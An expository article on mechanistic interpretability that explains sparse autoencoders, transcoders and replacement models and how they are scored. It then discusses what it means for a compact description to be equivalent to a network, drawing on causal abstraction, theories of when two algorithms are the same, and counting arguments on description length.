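# Compact descriptions of neural network features, and when they are equivalent to the original

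## Features and the simpler substitutes made for them

A compact description of a neural network feature is a short substitute, such as a few active units, an English sentence or a small program, for something the network has learned. Producing such descriptions is a central aim of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs. The networks themselves are nearly unreadable. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training gradually adjusted until the model predicted text well. No programmer chose the weights, and they come with no record of what they do.

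The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of a layer form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

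Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream. Every layer adds to this vector twice. Its attention part brings in information from other tokens, and its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the standard MLP as

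$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where $x$ is the residual-stream vector, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constant offsets and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. $W_1$ usually spreads $x$ over many more neurons than $x$ has entries, and $W_2$ folds the result back to the original size. Since each part only adds its output to the stream, a researcher can take out one MLP, put something simpler in its place and leave the rest of the network's weights as they were.

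### Features and superposition

In practice, "feature" usually means a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in Korean", but a more precise definition has proved hard to find. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but then "cat plus car" would qualify as readily as "cat". Counting only properties that humans understand excludes too much, because a network that predicts protein folding may rely on a chemical structure nobody has noticed yet. They mostly used a definition they call slightly circular: a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) still found no satisfying formal definition.

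Researchers agree more about the form features take. Many features appear to be directions in activation space, so the network's activation vector is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation with known exceptions, since some features seem to need several dimensions or a curved surface.

Directions often do not line up with single neurons, which makes interpretation harder. Anthropic's explainer *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and a neuron in a vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Polysemanticity is the term for a single neuron having several unrelated meanings.

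The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a small network trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

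A network can store more features if each is rarely active, because they then interfere with each other less often. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, a reading along either neighbour gives a false 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and a reading along either of the far directions gives −0.81. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a small negative offset removes the 0.31. But if both neighbours of an inactive feature are active with strength 1, the reading for the inactive feature is 0.62, which is much harder to filter out. Researchers call these false readings interference. Large networks have room for far more features than this two-dimensional example suggests, because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

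Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues point to work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. Neurons are also sometimes more coherent than the standard examples suggest. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested neurons in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with openly available weights. At their strongest activations, single neurons were about as coherent as the learned features that researchers use to replace them. Their meanings were mixed at weaker activations.

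### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a network packs many features into few dimensions, the natural remedy is to search for the feature directions themselves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with a small network of its own, which takes in an activation vector $x$ and tries to give the same vector back:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

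The ReLU term is a long list of feature activations, most of them zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active directions, weighted by their activations, plus an offset. The set of directions is called the dictionary. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* describes a layer of 512 neurons with a dictionary of more than 4,000 features.

Training minimises both the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and a penalty equal to the sum of the feature activations times a constant (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025, *SAEBench*). The penalty is used in place of the number of active features, which training cannot reduce directly because a small change in the weights usually leaves that number unchanged. Newer designs often drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

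Researchers also call the entries of a dictionary "features", which is confusing because the SAE's training produces these entries, and they may not match properties that the original network uses. For this reason, some authors call the entries "latents" instead.

A transcoder has the same form but a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

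$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $x$ is now the input to an MLP, and training pushes $\text{TC}(x)$ towards $\text{MLP}(x)$, the MLP's output, again with a sparsity penalty. An SAE therefore models what a layer represents. A transcoder models what the layer computes, and can take its place.

The reason for the switch becomes clear when someone asks how one feature gives rise to another. With an SAE on each side of an MLP, the path between two features still runs through the MLP's own neurons, often a great many of them, each with its own nonlinearity. A connection that a researcher finds on one input may vanish on the next. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct effect of feature $i$ on a feature $j$ in a later layer, for the same token, is a simple product:

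$$z_i(x)\,\big(d_i \cdot e_j\big)$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, which depends on the input, while $d_i$ (the column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ for feature $i$) and $e_j$ (the row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ for feature $j$) are fixed, so the second factor is the same for every input. Dunefsky and colleagues applied the same method to the vocabulary, ranking every token by its direct effect on one early feature in GPT-2 small. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". The feature evidently responds to European surnames, mostly Polish ones, and they could tell this from the weights alone.

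Sharkey and colleagues note that a dictionary typically has more parameters than the layer it describes. The description of any single input is still short, because it involves only the few features active on that input. Whether a dictionary counts as compact therefore depends on whether length is measured per input or by the total number of weights.

### Replacing every MLP at once

Networks often build up the same feature over several layers, and separate transcoders then find a new copy in each. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) avoids the repetition by letting a feature read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the formula for the output at layer $\ell$:

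$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

The vector $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell'$, and each $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}$ maps them to their contribution to $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is trained to match the true MLP outputs at all layers jointly. On a prompt about which country Copenhagen is in, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each leading to the next. The CLT replaced the whole chain with features at the first layer.

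The main drawback of a CLT is its size. It needs a separate decoder for every pair of reading and writing layers, so its parameter count grows with the square of the network's depth. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues at Google (2025) released SAEs and transcoders for all layers of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. However, the model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists CLTs only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

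Putting substitutes into a network produces a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer language model with their largest CLT, which has 10 million features, and left the attention parts unchanged. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the researchers kept only those that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up in a replacement model, because earlier substitutions distort the inputs to features in later layers.

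A local replacement model allows close study of a single prompt. It reuses the original model's attention patterns and normalisation factors (the numbers by which the network rescales its vectors) from that prompt, and it corrects the CLT's error at each layer. Its outputs match the original model's exactly, but only because of these corrections.

An attribution graph is a diagram of this local model's computation on its prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the leftover errors and the candidate outputs. Each arrow shows how much one node directly adds to another, and the arrows into a feature sum to its total input. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has three main paths. They start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features that promote each word's initial, and meet at the output.

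People or other models write the labels in such a diagram, since a dictionary entry is only a list of numbers. The usual method is to collect the passages on which a feature is most active and look for a pattern. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for 50 random transcoder features, shuffled among SAE features so that they could not tell which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41, a possible one in 8 and none in 1. Automated pipelines use a language model instead. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use, the model writes a description from example passages, then predicts from the description alone which new passages will activate the feature. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score. A label is therefore a hypothesis and can be poor. Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automated ones.

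### How researchers score a substitute

The simplest score is the average number of active features per token, written $L_0$. For the 10-million-feature CLT it is 88.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how closely a substitute reproduces the vectors it was trained to match:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{y}-y\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\bar{y}\|^2}$$

Here $y$ is the true vector, $\hat{y}$ is the substitute's version, $\bar{y}$ is the average of $y$ over the data, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. A score of 0 means the substitute reproduces $y$ exactly. A score of 1 means it does no better than always predicting $\bar{y}$, the baseline in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Other work, such as *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), reports explained variance, which is 1 minus this score.

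A close match between vectors does not guarantee that the network will behave as before, because a small error may lie in a direction on which later layers depend. Researchers therefore also run the network with the substitute in place and compare its next-token probabilities with the original's. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses two common measures. Top-1 agreement is the share of prompts on which both models have the same favourite token. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes in the other probabilities too:

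$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

where $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ are the probabilities that the original and the replacement give to token $t$. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the replacement gives them 0.6 and 0.4. They agree on the favourite, yet the divergence is about 0.23.

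FVU and KL divergence can rank the same substitutes in opposite orders. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of an MLP and added a trained linear correction. This substitute had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a much higher FVU, so part of what transcoders reconstruct seems to matter little for the model's predictions.

A KL divergence of 0.23 means little without something to compare it with. The usual yardstick is zero ablation, which sets the component's output to zero. For an MLP this means that the layer adds nothing to the residual stream. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) turns the comparison into a score:

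$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{substitute})}{D_{\text{KL}}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{zero ablation})}$$

A perfect substitute scores 1, and one no better than deletion scores 0. The "loss recovered" score of Karvonen and colleagues has the same end points but is computed from the model's cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability.

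Scores of this kind look too favorable when deleting the component greatly raises the loss. If zeroing a component raises the loss from 3 to 10, a substitute with a loss of 3.35 has recovered 95%, but an increase of 0.35 can still be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting a 16-million-entry dictionary into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. Dunefsky and colleagues instead used a baseline that replaces the MLP's output with its average over the data, which is usually harder to beat than replacing it with zero.

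All these scores compare activation vectors or final outputs, so a substitute could score well and still work by a different mechanism. The scores also leave open whether every feature a network learns has a compact substitute, or whether some have no description much shorter than the weights that produce them. Nor do they settle whether an equivalent substitute must match the original's outputs on every possible input, match them only on typical inputs, or reach them by the same steps.

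## What "equivalent" can mean: same outputs or same steps

Two systems are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. A weaker form requires the same outputs only for inputs from a stated distribution, such as ordinary web text. Scores such as KL divergence test this weaker form, because they compare outputs on a sample of text. Two systems are mechanistically equivalent if they give the same outputs and reach them through the same intermediate quantities and causal steps, at a stated level of detail.

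Even a function as simple as the larger of two numbers shows the difference. One small network could compute it as

$$\max(a,b) = b + \text{ReLU}(a-b)$$

and another as

$$\max(a,b) = \frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{\text{ReLU}(a-b)+\text{ReLU}(b-a)}{2}$$

The first formula starts from $b$ and adds the amount by which $a$ exceeds it, if any. The second starts from the average of $a$ and $b$ and adds half the gap between them. With $a=3$ and $b=1$, the first gives $1+2=3$ and the second gives $2+1=3$. They agree on every other pair of numbers too, so comparing their outputs on different inputs can't distinguish them. A researcher can distinguish them by intervening on the unit $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$. If it is set to zero for the same $a$ and $b$, the first formula gives 1 and the second gives 2.

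The choice of distribution matters just as much, since a description can be short only because the set of inputs is narrow. Suppose $a$ is never smaller than $b$ in the test data. Then "return $a$" is a perfect substitute on that distribution and shorter than either formula, but it fails when $b$ is larger.

### When two programs are the same algorithm

Cognitive scientists faced this problem before interpretability researchers did. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for analysing any information-processing machine. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure it uses to turn one into the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Two calculators that add are alike at the computational level, but they differ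 at the algorithmic level if one works in binary and the other in decimal.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, place a network's matrix multiplications at the implementation level. Researchers already know essentially everything about this level formally, but they lack an explanation at the algorithmic level. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, also place the aim of mechanistic interpretability at the algorithmic level, between the raw weights and the network's input-output behavior.

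The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar distinction for computer models of the mind in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). A model is weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same answers. It is strongly equivalent if it also produces them with the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Pylyshyn looked for evidence beyond the answers, such as reaction times. If people take longer on some problems, a strongly equivalent model should need more steps for them.

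Strong equivalence assumes that "the same algorithm" has a definite meaning. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argued in *When are two algorithms the same?* that the phrase has no sufficiently precise meaning. They were responding to the logician Richard Shore, who had asked for a formal definition that would distinguish programs expressing the same algorithm from programs that only compute the same function.

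One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The modern version divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. Starting from 30 and 4, the modern version reaches 4 and 2 in one step, while Euclid's takes seven. Euclid's version is slower, but a child who hasn't learned division can carry it out. Most mathematicians still call both the Euclidean algorithm.

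The two versions become the same program on a Turing machine (an idealised computer with very simple operations) that writes the number 5 as five strokes, because the natural way to divide on such a machine is to subtract repeatedly. Whether the versions differ therefore depends on how finely one describes the steps. A further variant, also called Euclid's algorithm, replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple, and on some inputs all its intermediate values are different.

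Whether two programs count as the same algorithm also depends on one's purpose. Suppose one program computes $g$, another computes $f$, and someone needs $f(g(x))$. They can compute $g(x)$, store it, and run the second program on it. Or they can avoid storing $g(x)$ by rerunning the first program whenever the second needs another character. The first method is faster, but the second needs far less memory. Blass and colleagues point out that someone working under strict limits on time or memory would consider these different algorithms, while others may consider the difference an implementation detail.

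Their last objection is that small differences add up. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion (putting each paper in its place among those already in order) and then merging the stacks. This is the standard algorithm mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and a different standard algorithm, insertion sort, if a single stack holds them all. Making the stacks slightly larger hardly seems to create a new algorithm, yet enough of these changes turn mergesort into insertion sort. An equivalence relation doesn't allow this, because if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C.

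Later papers have kept trying to define when two algorithms are the same. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, so two differently written programs can express the same algorithm, but this leaves open what a trace should record. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which reuses the earlier paper's title, uses a metric, or measure of distance, instead of a yes-or-no answer. Anyone claiming mechanistic equivalence for a neural network therefore has to name the intermediate quantities the claim covers, because a description may match the network's steps at a coarse level but differ from them at a finer one.

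### Weight changes that alter nothing

The strictest standard would be identical weights, but this is too strict, because many sets of weights carry out plainly the same steps. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) describes two changes that never affect a ReLU network's outputs. The first is to reorder the neurons in a hidden layer, moving their weights along with them. The second is to multiply everything that goes into a neuron by a positive number $\alpha$ and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. This works because

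$$\text{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(z) \quad\text{for } \alpha>0$$

In the first formula for the maximum, for instance, $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$ could become $\tfrac{1}{2}\text{ReLU}(2a-2b)$.

Even a small layer has a huge number of such variants. According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), a layer of $d$ neurons has $d!$ possible orders and $d$ independent scale factors, so ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Reordering neurons leaves the network's outputs unchanged with any nonlinear function, but rescaling can change them, as it does with the S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh.

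Other changes keep the network's function the same but alter what single neurons do. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) uses two such changes. One adds a neuron with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing effect, and the other splits a neuron into two identical copies and halves their outgoing weights. After a split, setting one copy to zero removes only half of the original neuron's contribution. Intervening on one neuron at a time would therefore show a difference between two networks that work in the same way. To avoid this, a researcher has to treat both copies as a single variable.

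A network's outputs sometimes determine its weights, up to simple changes. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) cites a proof that every architecture includes some ReLU networks for which reordering neurons and rescaling their weights are the only changes that preserve the function. If two networks of this kind agree on every input, they have the same weights up to those two changes, so they compute their outputs in the same steps. Other ReLU networks can be changed in more ways without altering their function. The result also compares only networks of the same architecture, so it has little bearing on a compact substitute, which is built differently from the original.

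### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction, the leading formal test of mechanistic equivalence, compares groups of neurons with the variables of an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The paper's running example is a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The puzzle presents two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does.

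The test begins by writing the proposed algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one:

$$B_1=[x_1=x_2],\qquad B_2=[x_3=x_4],\qquad C=[B_1=B_2]$$

A bracket is true when the statement inside it holds, so $B_1$ and $B_2$ indicate whether the first and second pairs match, and $C$ is the answer.

Next comes the network. A small one, adapted from an example by Geiger and colleagues, takes four inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its first hidden layer computes

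$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\text{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\text{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)$$

Let $d_1=h_1+h_2$ and $d_2=h_3+h_4$. Each is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it does not. The remaining layers compute

$$y=\text{ReLU}\big(|d_1-d_2|-0.99\,(d_1+d_2)\big)$$

which is 0 when the answer is "yes" and 0.01 when it is "no".

The researcher then proposes a map from network states to the algorithm's variables. Here $B_1$ is true when $h_1 = h_2$, $B_2$ is true when $h_3 = h_4$, and $C$ is true when $y = 0$. The neurons between the first hidden layer and the output have no counterpart in the algorithm, because it describes the network at a coarser level.

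Finally, the researcher makes matching interventions on both systems. The usual kind is an interchange intervention, which gives a variable the value it would have had on another input. On the base input (1,1,0,1), the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "no". The intervention on the algorithm sets $B_1$ to its value on the source input (1,0,0,0), whose first pair does not match. $B_1$ and $B_2$ are now both false, so the algorithm's answer changes to "yes". The matching intervention on the network overwrites $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their values on the source input, 1 and 0. Then $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both 1, $y$ is 0, and the network also answers "yes".

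The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the two keep matching under all the interventions that the map covers. In symbols,

$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big)=\text{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The function $\omega$ translates that intervention into one on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's resulting state into values of the algorithm's variables. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) observes, this equation alone does not show where the network represents each variable. For that, the map must also assign each variable its own group of neurons, as in the example.

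Features in trained networks seldom line up with single neurons, so distributed alignment search looks for coordinates that match them better. It rotates a layer's activation vector, replaces some of the new coordinates with their values from the source input, rotates the vector back and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the rotation to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's. The share of matches on new examples is the interchange-intervention accuracy. Geiger and colleagues describe a test on a network trained on the pairs puzzle, where no groups of neurons corresponded to $B_1$ and $B_2$, but a rotation of the hidden layer revealed both.

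Allowing new coordinates changes the verdict on the two formulas for the maximum. Suppose that the second network's hidden layer holds $m=(a+b)/2$, $u=\text{ReLU}(a-b)$ and $v=\text{ReLU}(b-a)$. Replace $m$ with the new coordinate

$$n=m-\frac{u-v}{2}$$

Since $u-v$ always equals $a-b$, $n$ equals $b$. The output, $m+(u+v)/2$, becomes $n+u$, which is the first formula. Setting $u$ to zero while holding $n$ fixed now gives 1, as in the first network. The two formulas' steps differ if a researcher intervenes on single units, but match after a linear change of coordinates. A test of mechanistic equivalence therefore has to specify which changes of coordinates it allows.

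### The triviality objection

With no restriction at all, the test loses its force. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
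- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own and leave at least one spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that an activation vector identifies the input that produced it. An unrestricted map can therefore work like a lookup table: it identifies the input, computes the value the algorithm's variable would have, and stores that value in one of the new coordinates. When a researcher changes that coordinate, the third assumption guarantees that the map can return an activation vector that leads to the required output. The map then performs the computation that the test was supposed to detect in the network. The network can pass the test as long as its outputs match the algorithm's, so the test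 no longer distinguishes mechanistic equivalence from extensional equivalence.

Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps, since a proof that they exist does not show that anyone can find them. On a small network trained on the pairs puzzle, linear maps worked well in the early layers and much worse in the third. This result, taken alone, would suggest that the network represents $B_1$ and $B_2$ early on. Non-linear maps, in the form of small invertible networks, were nearly perfect at all three layers. They also reached more than 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

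In the language-model experiments, the task was to complete a text that mentions Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised Pythia models (a family of open language models) with 31 million to 410 million parameters, even though these models could not do the task and so violated the theorem's last assumption. The map must therefore have supplied the missing computation. In the largest model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training.

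One algorithm for the pairs puzzle stores the first object, and every type of map scored about 50% on it, although the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist. A non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but not the full training set of 1.28 million. The map in the proof was probably too complicated for the small invertible network to learn.

Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an older argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a program requires only some mapping between physical states and program states, the idea of implementation becomes trivial, because suitable mappings are too easy to find. Later philosophers hoped to avoid this problem by also requiring the causal structure to match. The theorem shows that this requirement is not enough if the mapping is unrestricted.

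### Narrower maps and new inputs

One reply is to allow only linear maps. Many features appear to be directions, and linear maps distinguished the trained language model from the random one better than non-linear maps did. But Sutter and colleagues could find no principled justification for the restriction, and it would miss any feature that a network encodes non-linearly. For example, Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction.

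Linear maps can also be too permissive. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model with a direction that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". An added neuron records whether the subject of the sentence is a man or a woman, but it has no outgoing weights, so the model never uses it. If a test uses a coordinate halfway between the verb direction and the neuron's direction, swapping its value between a sentence about a man and one about a woman also moves the activations along the verb direction, and can turn "is" into "are". The test would then wrongly indicate that the model chooses singular or plural verbs by gender. The paper calls such a result a parasite feature. It combines a direction that only separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output.

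The same thing happened in a case that looked plausible. According to a hypothesis from an interpretability benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers using a variable for carrying the one. Switching that variable off in 27 + 64 should then change the answer from 91 to 81. Researchers had failed to find the variable using rotations. With a slightly more flexible linear map, they found coordinates with strong effects of this kind, but the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that shifted the answer by ten. Removing both directions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model did not need them to add, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

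Another reply is to require that a map work on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues accept that an unrestricted map shows a minimal kind of implementation, since it gives a researcher real control over the network. But they deny that it always gives a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations and after further training, which a lookup table cannot do.

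An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. They trained maps on texts with one set of names and tested them on texts with different names. Even complex maps now failed on the random language model, while on the trained model non-linear maps remained perfect and linear ones still did fairly well. Testing with new names therefore distinguished the model that had learned the task from the one that had not, which ordinary test examples had not done.

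Still, the parasite features also worked on fresh examples, so success on new inputs of the same kind is not sufficient either. Removing the directions was informative because it tested whether the model relies on them when nobody intervenes.

### Behavioural and explanatory faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness, one concerning outputs and the other concerning steps. An explanation is behaviourally faithful to the extent that it produces the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful, over a stated distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives at each layer closely match the network's own. The second kind rests on the idea that a trained network contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the structures it has learned. They argue that each network has only one such explanation, which is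 hard to reconcile with experiments in which many rival explanations fit one tiny network.

Taken literally, the definition is too strict in one respect. Reordering a network's neurons leaves the steps the same, but the activations no longer match entry by entry. Comparing them then requires a map between the two sets of activations, which again raises the question of which maps to allow. Transcoders largely avoid this problem because they write to the same residual stream as the MLPs they replace.

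The definition is too weak in another respect, as cross-layer transcoders show. A good one matches every MLP's output closely, so it comes close to satisfying the definition. Yet it can collapse a chain of features into the first layer, as in the Copenhagen example. If the original network builds its output through such a chain, the cross-layer transcoder gives the right activations but skips the steps between them. Intervening halfway along the chain would then affect the later layers of the original, but could not affect transcoder features that read only from the first layer. Matching activations on ordinary inputs therefore does not guarantee matching results under interventions.

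Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the right level of precision depends on the purpose, much as Blass and colleagues do for algorithms. A rough account may be enough to monitor or steer a model, but a guarantee about a safety-critical system would need a more exact account.

### Whether steps matter when outputs agree

Some researchers care whether a description gets the steps wrong only if that leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. On this view, two systems that give the same output for every possible input are equivalent. Others answer that how a system produces its outputs is a separate fact from what the outputs are. For example, one system might multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, but a description of how one works would be false of the other.

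Geiger and colleagues partly accept the first view. For a single system at a single time, with exactly specified behaviour, they find it hard to see what more anyone could demand than the control causal abstraction provides, even with an unrestricted map. But they think researchers are almost never in that position. No one can run a language model on every possible text, so the claim that two systems always give the same outputs usually goes beyond what anyone has observed. Knowing that the systems take the same steps is one of the better reasons to believe that claim.

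Two systems that agree can also stop agreeing after a change. Suppose further training raises the weight on $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$ by 10% in both networks that compute the maximum. With $a=3$ and $b=1$, the first now gives 3.2 and the second 3.1. Someone who plans to edit or retrain a network therefore needs to consider its steps, while someone who only wants to predict the outputs of a fixed network can ignore them if the agreement is complete.

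## Theoretical arguments on whether a short description must exist

Most functions have no short description, and simple counting proves it. Take the functions that answer yes or no to an input of ten bits. There are $2^{10}=1024$ possible inputs and two possible answers to each, so there are $2^{1024}$ such functions. The number of descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits is only

$$2^0+2^1+\dots+2^{999}=2^{1000}-1$$

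Each description picks out at most one function, so fewer than one function in $2^{24}$ (about 16.8 million) has a description shorter than 1,000 bits, even though listing a function's answers takes only 1,024 bits. This is true in any language, including English and Python, because the argument depends only on the number of possible strings.

If a description only has to be right on 90% of the inputs, the required length falls by roughly half. Each description then covers every function that differs from it on at most 102 inputs, which is at most about $2^{479}$ functions. Together, all descriptions under 500 bits still cover fewer than one function in 35 trillion.

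But training does not draw a network's features at random from all possible functions. A neuron with ten inputs has ten weights and an offset. If each takes 8 bits, the neuron takes 88 bits, so such neurons can compute at most $2^{88}$ of the $2^{1024}$ functions, and each of those has an 88-bit description. The difference in length is far greater in a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a list of a feature's responses to every possible 100-token passage would have about $10^{470}$ entries, while the weights that produce those responses fit on a disk.

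The harder question is whether a feature has a description much shorter than its weights. The counting argument also applies to weights, so most settings of a billion bits of weights have no description much shorter than a billion bits. However, a description of what the weights compute can leave out details that make no difference, such as the order of the neurons. More importantly, training favours atypical weights that reflect regularities in the data. The counting argument therefore does not establish whether training tends to find functions with short descriptions.

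### Programs, explanations and readable descriptions

"The shortest description of a feature" can mean the shortest program that produces it, the shortest explanation of why it behaves as it does, or the shortest account a person can follow. These can differ greatly in length.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A program that prints a trained network's weights may need only the training code, the data and the random seed, because repeating the training exactly produces the same weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of what networks do, gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, without any training data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a seed therefore determine all its weights. A short program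 can contain all three, but reading it would not reveal what a particular feature does, and running it means repeating the whole training.

Kolmogorov complexity also treats randomness as complexity. A record of a million coin flips scores nearly as high as possible, although "a million coin flips" covers everything important about it. A related measure, sophistication, counts only structure. It is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the object is a typical member, so the coin flips score close to zero. Sophistication seems better suited to networks, whose weights start out random and gain structure during training. ARC's best guess is that an explanation should be a series of such programs, starting with a short one that takes very long to run and continuing with longer, faster ones.

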